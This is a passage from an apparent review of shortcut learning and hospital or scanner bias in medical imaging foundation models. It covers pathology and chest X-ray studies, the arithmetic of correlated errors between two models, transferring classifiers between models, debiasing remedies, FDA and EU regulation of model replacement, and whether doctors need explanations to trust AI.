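### From a readable hospital to a wrong diagnosis

A classifier may ignore which hospital a slide came from even if the representation contains that information. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training classifiers on six pathology models, using slides from two hospitals at a time. The study varied how closely the diagnosis was tied to the hospital, from no association to the strongest possible, and kept the number of training slides constant. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would do badly.

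Accuracy fell across models and four sets of slides as the association in the training data grew stronger. Each model's score was its average accuracy over all strengths of association, where guessing gives 50%. With one way of combining patches into a diagnosis, CONCH averaged 88.8% on a breast cancer task and the Kaiko model 61.7%. KEEP, one of the two most robust models when judged by its representations, averaged 85.7% on the breast cancer task but only 54.8% on finding cancer in lymph nodes. This average combines accuracy with robustness, so KEEP may be poor at the lymph node task itself rather than less robust on it.

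Strong associations of this kind exist in real data. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of samples from more than 140 institutions, each source-site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that the code therefore predicts the type of cancer perfectly. Two teams that train on this collection independently could both produce models that use the same shortcut.

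### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

This problem has been documented for longer in radiology models. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested pneumonia detectors on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. It has become a standard reference on models that use the markers staff place on X-rays as shortcuts.

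During the pandemic, researchers reported many AI systems that accurately detected COVID-19 in radiographs. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used explanation methods to show that such systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. The paper traces the problem to how researchers had collected the training data. Other teams had collected data in the same way for CT scans and other diseases.

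A successful test at another hospital does not rule out that a model relies on a shortcut. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a detector that recognizes portable X-rays will seem to work at both. It will fail at a third hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone. Agreement between models does not rule out a shortcut either, because two detectors trained at these hospitals could agree on almost every patient just by recognizing portable X-rays.

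Models can also detect properties that doctors do not expect to find in an image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) examines whether models can recognize patients' recorded race, and later work describes such predictions as accurate for chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. A diagnostic classifier could use this information and treat groups of patients differently, although a model's ability to predict race does not show that its diagnoses depend on race.

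*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a follow-up on ultrasound videos of the heart, suggests that "race" may be the wrong name for what such models detect. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at other institutions, as expected, since hearts are known to differ by age and sex. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well to other institutions. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large collections of patients. Two models that both predict recorded race could therefore be detecting different characteristics.

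### When two models make the same mistakes

Shared shortcuts also make a second model less useful as a second opinion. If one model is wrong on a fraction e₁ of cases and another on e₂, both are wrong on a fraction

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table shows the consequences for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

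| Error correlation | Both wrong | Models disagree | First model's errors that the second contradicts | Wrong answers among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 68% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

A single shortcut used by two models can produce a correlation near 0.5 between their errors. Suppose the shortcut points to the wrong answer for one patient in ten, and each model is wrong on 70% of these patients and 3.3% of the others. Each model then has an overall error rate of 10%. Even if the models' errors are independent within each group, both models are wrong on 5% of all patients, and the error correlation is 0.44.

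De Jong and colleagues traced errors to a cause that all ten pathology models share, but this does not show how often two models fail on the same patch. Similarity scores cannot replace measuring this directly. In the ReSi benchmark, even the best score correlated only moderately with actual differences in predictions for the image and language models described earlier.

A hospital can measure the error correlation directly if it has cases with confirmed diagnoses. Among 1,000 such cases, two models that are each wrong on 100 should both be wrong on about 10 if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on 55, the correlation is 0.5. But the overall correlation can hide a dangerous overlap. If only ten of the 1,000 patients have a rare disease and both models miss all ten, those cases hardly affect the correlation. The hospital therefore needs to count shared errors separately for each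 serious condition, which may require cases from several years.

Despite these limits, disagreement between models is a practical way to choose cases for a doctor to review. With an error correlation of 0.5, a hospital that reads 200 scans a day would review about 18 of them, and a doctor who judged these correctly would catch 45% of the first model's errors. Among models that are accurate enough, the second should be the one whose errors overlap least with the first's. Low similarity between two models' representations does not reliably indicate low overlap in their errors. The hospital would also have to check how many errors remain in the cases where the models agree, since doctors may look at those less carefully.

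### Moving a classifier or its explanation

The strongest case for shared structure comes from the tests on chest X-rays, in which a linear map transferred an existing classifier to a new model with almost no loss of AUROC. A developer could use such a map to keep a diagnostic product running when its foundation model changes, or to find out quickly whether a new model is worth a full evaluation.

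AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score falls by 0.1 after the transfer. But if the program raises an alarm at scores above 0.5, patients whose old scores were between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer trigger one. The developer therefore needs labeled local cases to reset the threshold, and should report missed cases and false alarms for each finding and patient group.

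A good transfer also preserves the old classifier's mistakes. The map is trained to reproduce the old model's representations, so a classifier that detected chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs will probably keep doing so. If the original validation didn't reveal this error, comparing the old and new versions won't reveal it either. Only cases with a chest tube but no collapsed lung, or a collapsed lung but no chest tube, would expose it.

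Descriptions of concepts could be transferred to new models in a similar way. Researchers have attached new language models to a shared dictionary while keeping its existing entries and their descriptions. A hospital could use the same method to avoid explaining every new model from scratch. It would first have to confirm that an entry responds to the same findings in its own images, and that changing the entry affects the new model's diagnosis. In the language models, entries with the same description sometimes had different effects on the text the models wrote.

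### Checking several models for one shortcut

Because so many models encode the scanner and the hospital, researchers can prepare one set of test images and use it for all of them. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight pathology models. For each of 2,875 patients with colorectal cancer, one tissue section was prepared and scanned in the UK, and another section of the same tumor was stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. A patient's predicted outcome should not change with the scanner or laboratory.

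For each foundation model, the researchers trained classifiers to predict survival and compared the predictions for different images of the same patient. Two images received the same prediction about 80% of the time with Hibou-L, about 86% with Phikon-v2, and 90% to 93% with the other six models. A linear probe trained on slides from one clinical trial could also identify which scanner was used for slides from another trial, with an accuracy of at least 98.6% for every model. The scanner was slightly harder to identify from Hibou-L than from the other models, even though predictions based on Hibou-L were the least consistent. How easily a probe could identify the scanner therefore did not show how much the scanner affected the predictions.

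The researchers then applied one remedy to all eight foundation models without changing the models themselves. While training the classifiers, they added a penalty for different predictions on the same tissue and another term that made the representations of the same spot on different scanners more similar. Agreement rose above 95% for every model except Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. For predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the average AUROC with Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement from 83% to 97%.

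The best weight for the remedy's added terms ranged from 20 to 150 across models in the survival task and from 7.5 to 150 in the lymph node task. The models' ranking by consistency also differed between the tasks. Hibou-L was the least consistent in predicting survival but about as consistent as the best models in the lymph node task before the remedy. A hospital could thus reuse the images and the procedure, but it would have to repeat the test for each model and each diagnosis.

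A correction that ignores the diagnosis can make performance worse. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard method that removes differences in average and spread between hospitals. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. Other groups retrain the foundation model itself, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does for ten models.

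Dictionaries offer a more targeted approach. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one pathology model, using images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners. They trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the dictionary entries, then set the entries it relied on most to zero before predicting whether the cancer would return. If several models shared a dictionary, one list of scanner-related entries might work for all of them.

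So far the benefits are small. On the two scanners, the average AUROC was 0.684 with the model's original representations, 0.693 with the full dictionary and 0.696 after the researchers removed 256 of its 3,840 entries. Most of the gain came from using the dictionary, not from removing the scanner entries. For tissue prepared in ways absent from the dictionary's training data, the full dictionary lowered the average from 0.614 to 0.609, and removing 3,500 entries raised it to 0.622. For thinner tissue sections, the full dictionary lowered AUROC from 0.605 to 0.578, and removing 3,500 entries raised it only to 0.586. The unwanted signal was probably not confined to a few entries, since the best average on unfamiliar tissue required removing most of the dictionary. Witte and colleagues leave tests on other foundation models to future work.

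### What replacing a model requires

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve future changes to a medical device along with the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the approved plan, it does not need a new submission for each change.

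The guidance favors a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan to adopt "any model with the same concepts" would probably be too vague. A more realistic plan would name the type of model, explain how to fit the linear map, and set the lowest acceptable performance for each finding and patient group. Evidence of shared concepts could help the manufacturer decide which risks to test, for example by showing that both models encode which scanner produced the image, but it would not replace the performance tests.

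The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence of safety and performance. The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, although as of October 2026 these do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A manufacturer that expects to replace its foundation model therefore has a reason to include the replacement and its tests in the original documentation. Agreement between the old and new models does not by itself show that the new system still complies.

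### Trust in explanations and trust in tests

Some of the interest in shared concepts comes from the view that doctors need to understand a system before they can trust it. Baxter and Germani (2026) argue for this view on philosophical grounds in *Foundational values for foundation models*. No doctor can always be right, so medicine judges a decision partly by whether the doctor had good reasons and followed the guidelines. "The program is usually right" is a weak reason for treating a particular patient, especially if the doctor has seen something that the program may have missed.

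Baxter and Germani also suggest that an explanation is more likely to reflect the disease itself if several independent models give it for the same kind of patient. This is the best argument for inferring that a shared concept is medically right, but it requires the models to be independent. Models from different companies are not independent if their training data contain the same shortcut. For example, they might all explain a cancer diagnosis by a color that comes from the laboratory's stain. Agreement is more convincing when the models learned from hospitals with different equipment and different kinds of patients.

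The opposing view is that evidence that a system works is enough to justify trusting it. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it helps, although nobody fully understands how. An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong about what the model did, whereas a well-designed trial measures what happens to patients. Current models fall short by this standard too. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the field lacks prospective validation based on patients' outcomes. The paper does not treat performance as sufficient, however, because it also regards the models' opacity as an obstacle to holding anyone accountable for an error.

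The COVID-19 detectors show why the two views are less opposed in practice. The systems had looked good in accuracy tests, but explanation methods revealed the confounders, which gave researchers a specific weakness to test for. An explanation can therefore be valuable even if no doctor sees it.

Whether explanations help doctors in practice is a separate question, which researchers can study by having doctors read the same cases with and without explanations. The study has to measure separately how often doctors accept correct and incorrect advice. If an explanation raises the share of correct answers that doctors accept from 80% to 90%, but also raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 60%, doctors trust the program more but are worse at noticing its mistakes.

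Evidence of shared concepts could have the same effect. Knowing that two models both represent collapsed lungs cannot help a doctor tell which answers are wrong, because it is equally true for every patient. A warning that the models disagree about a particular patient might help.
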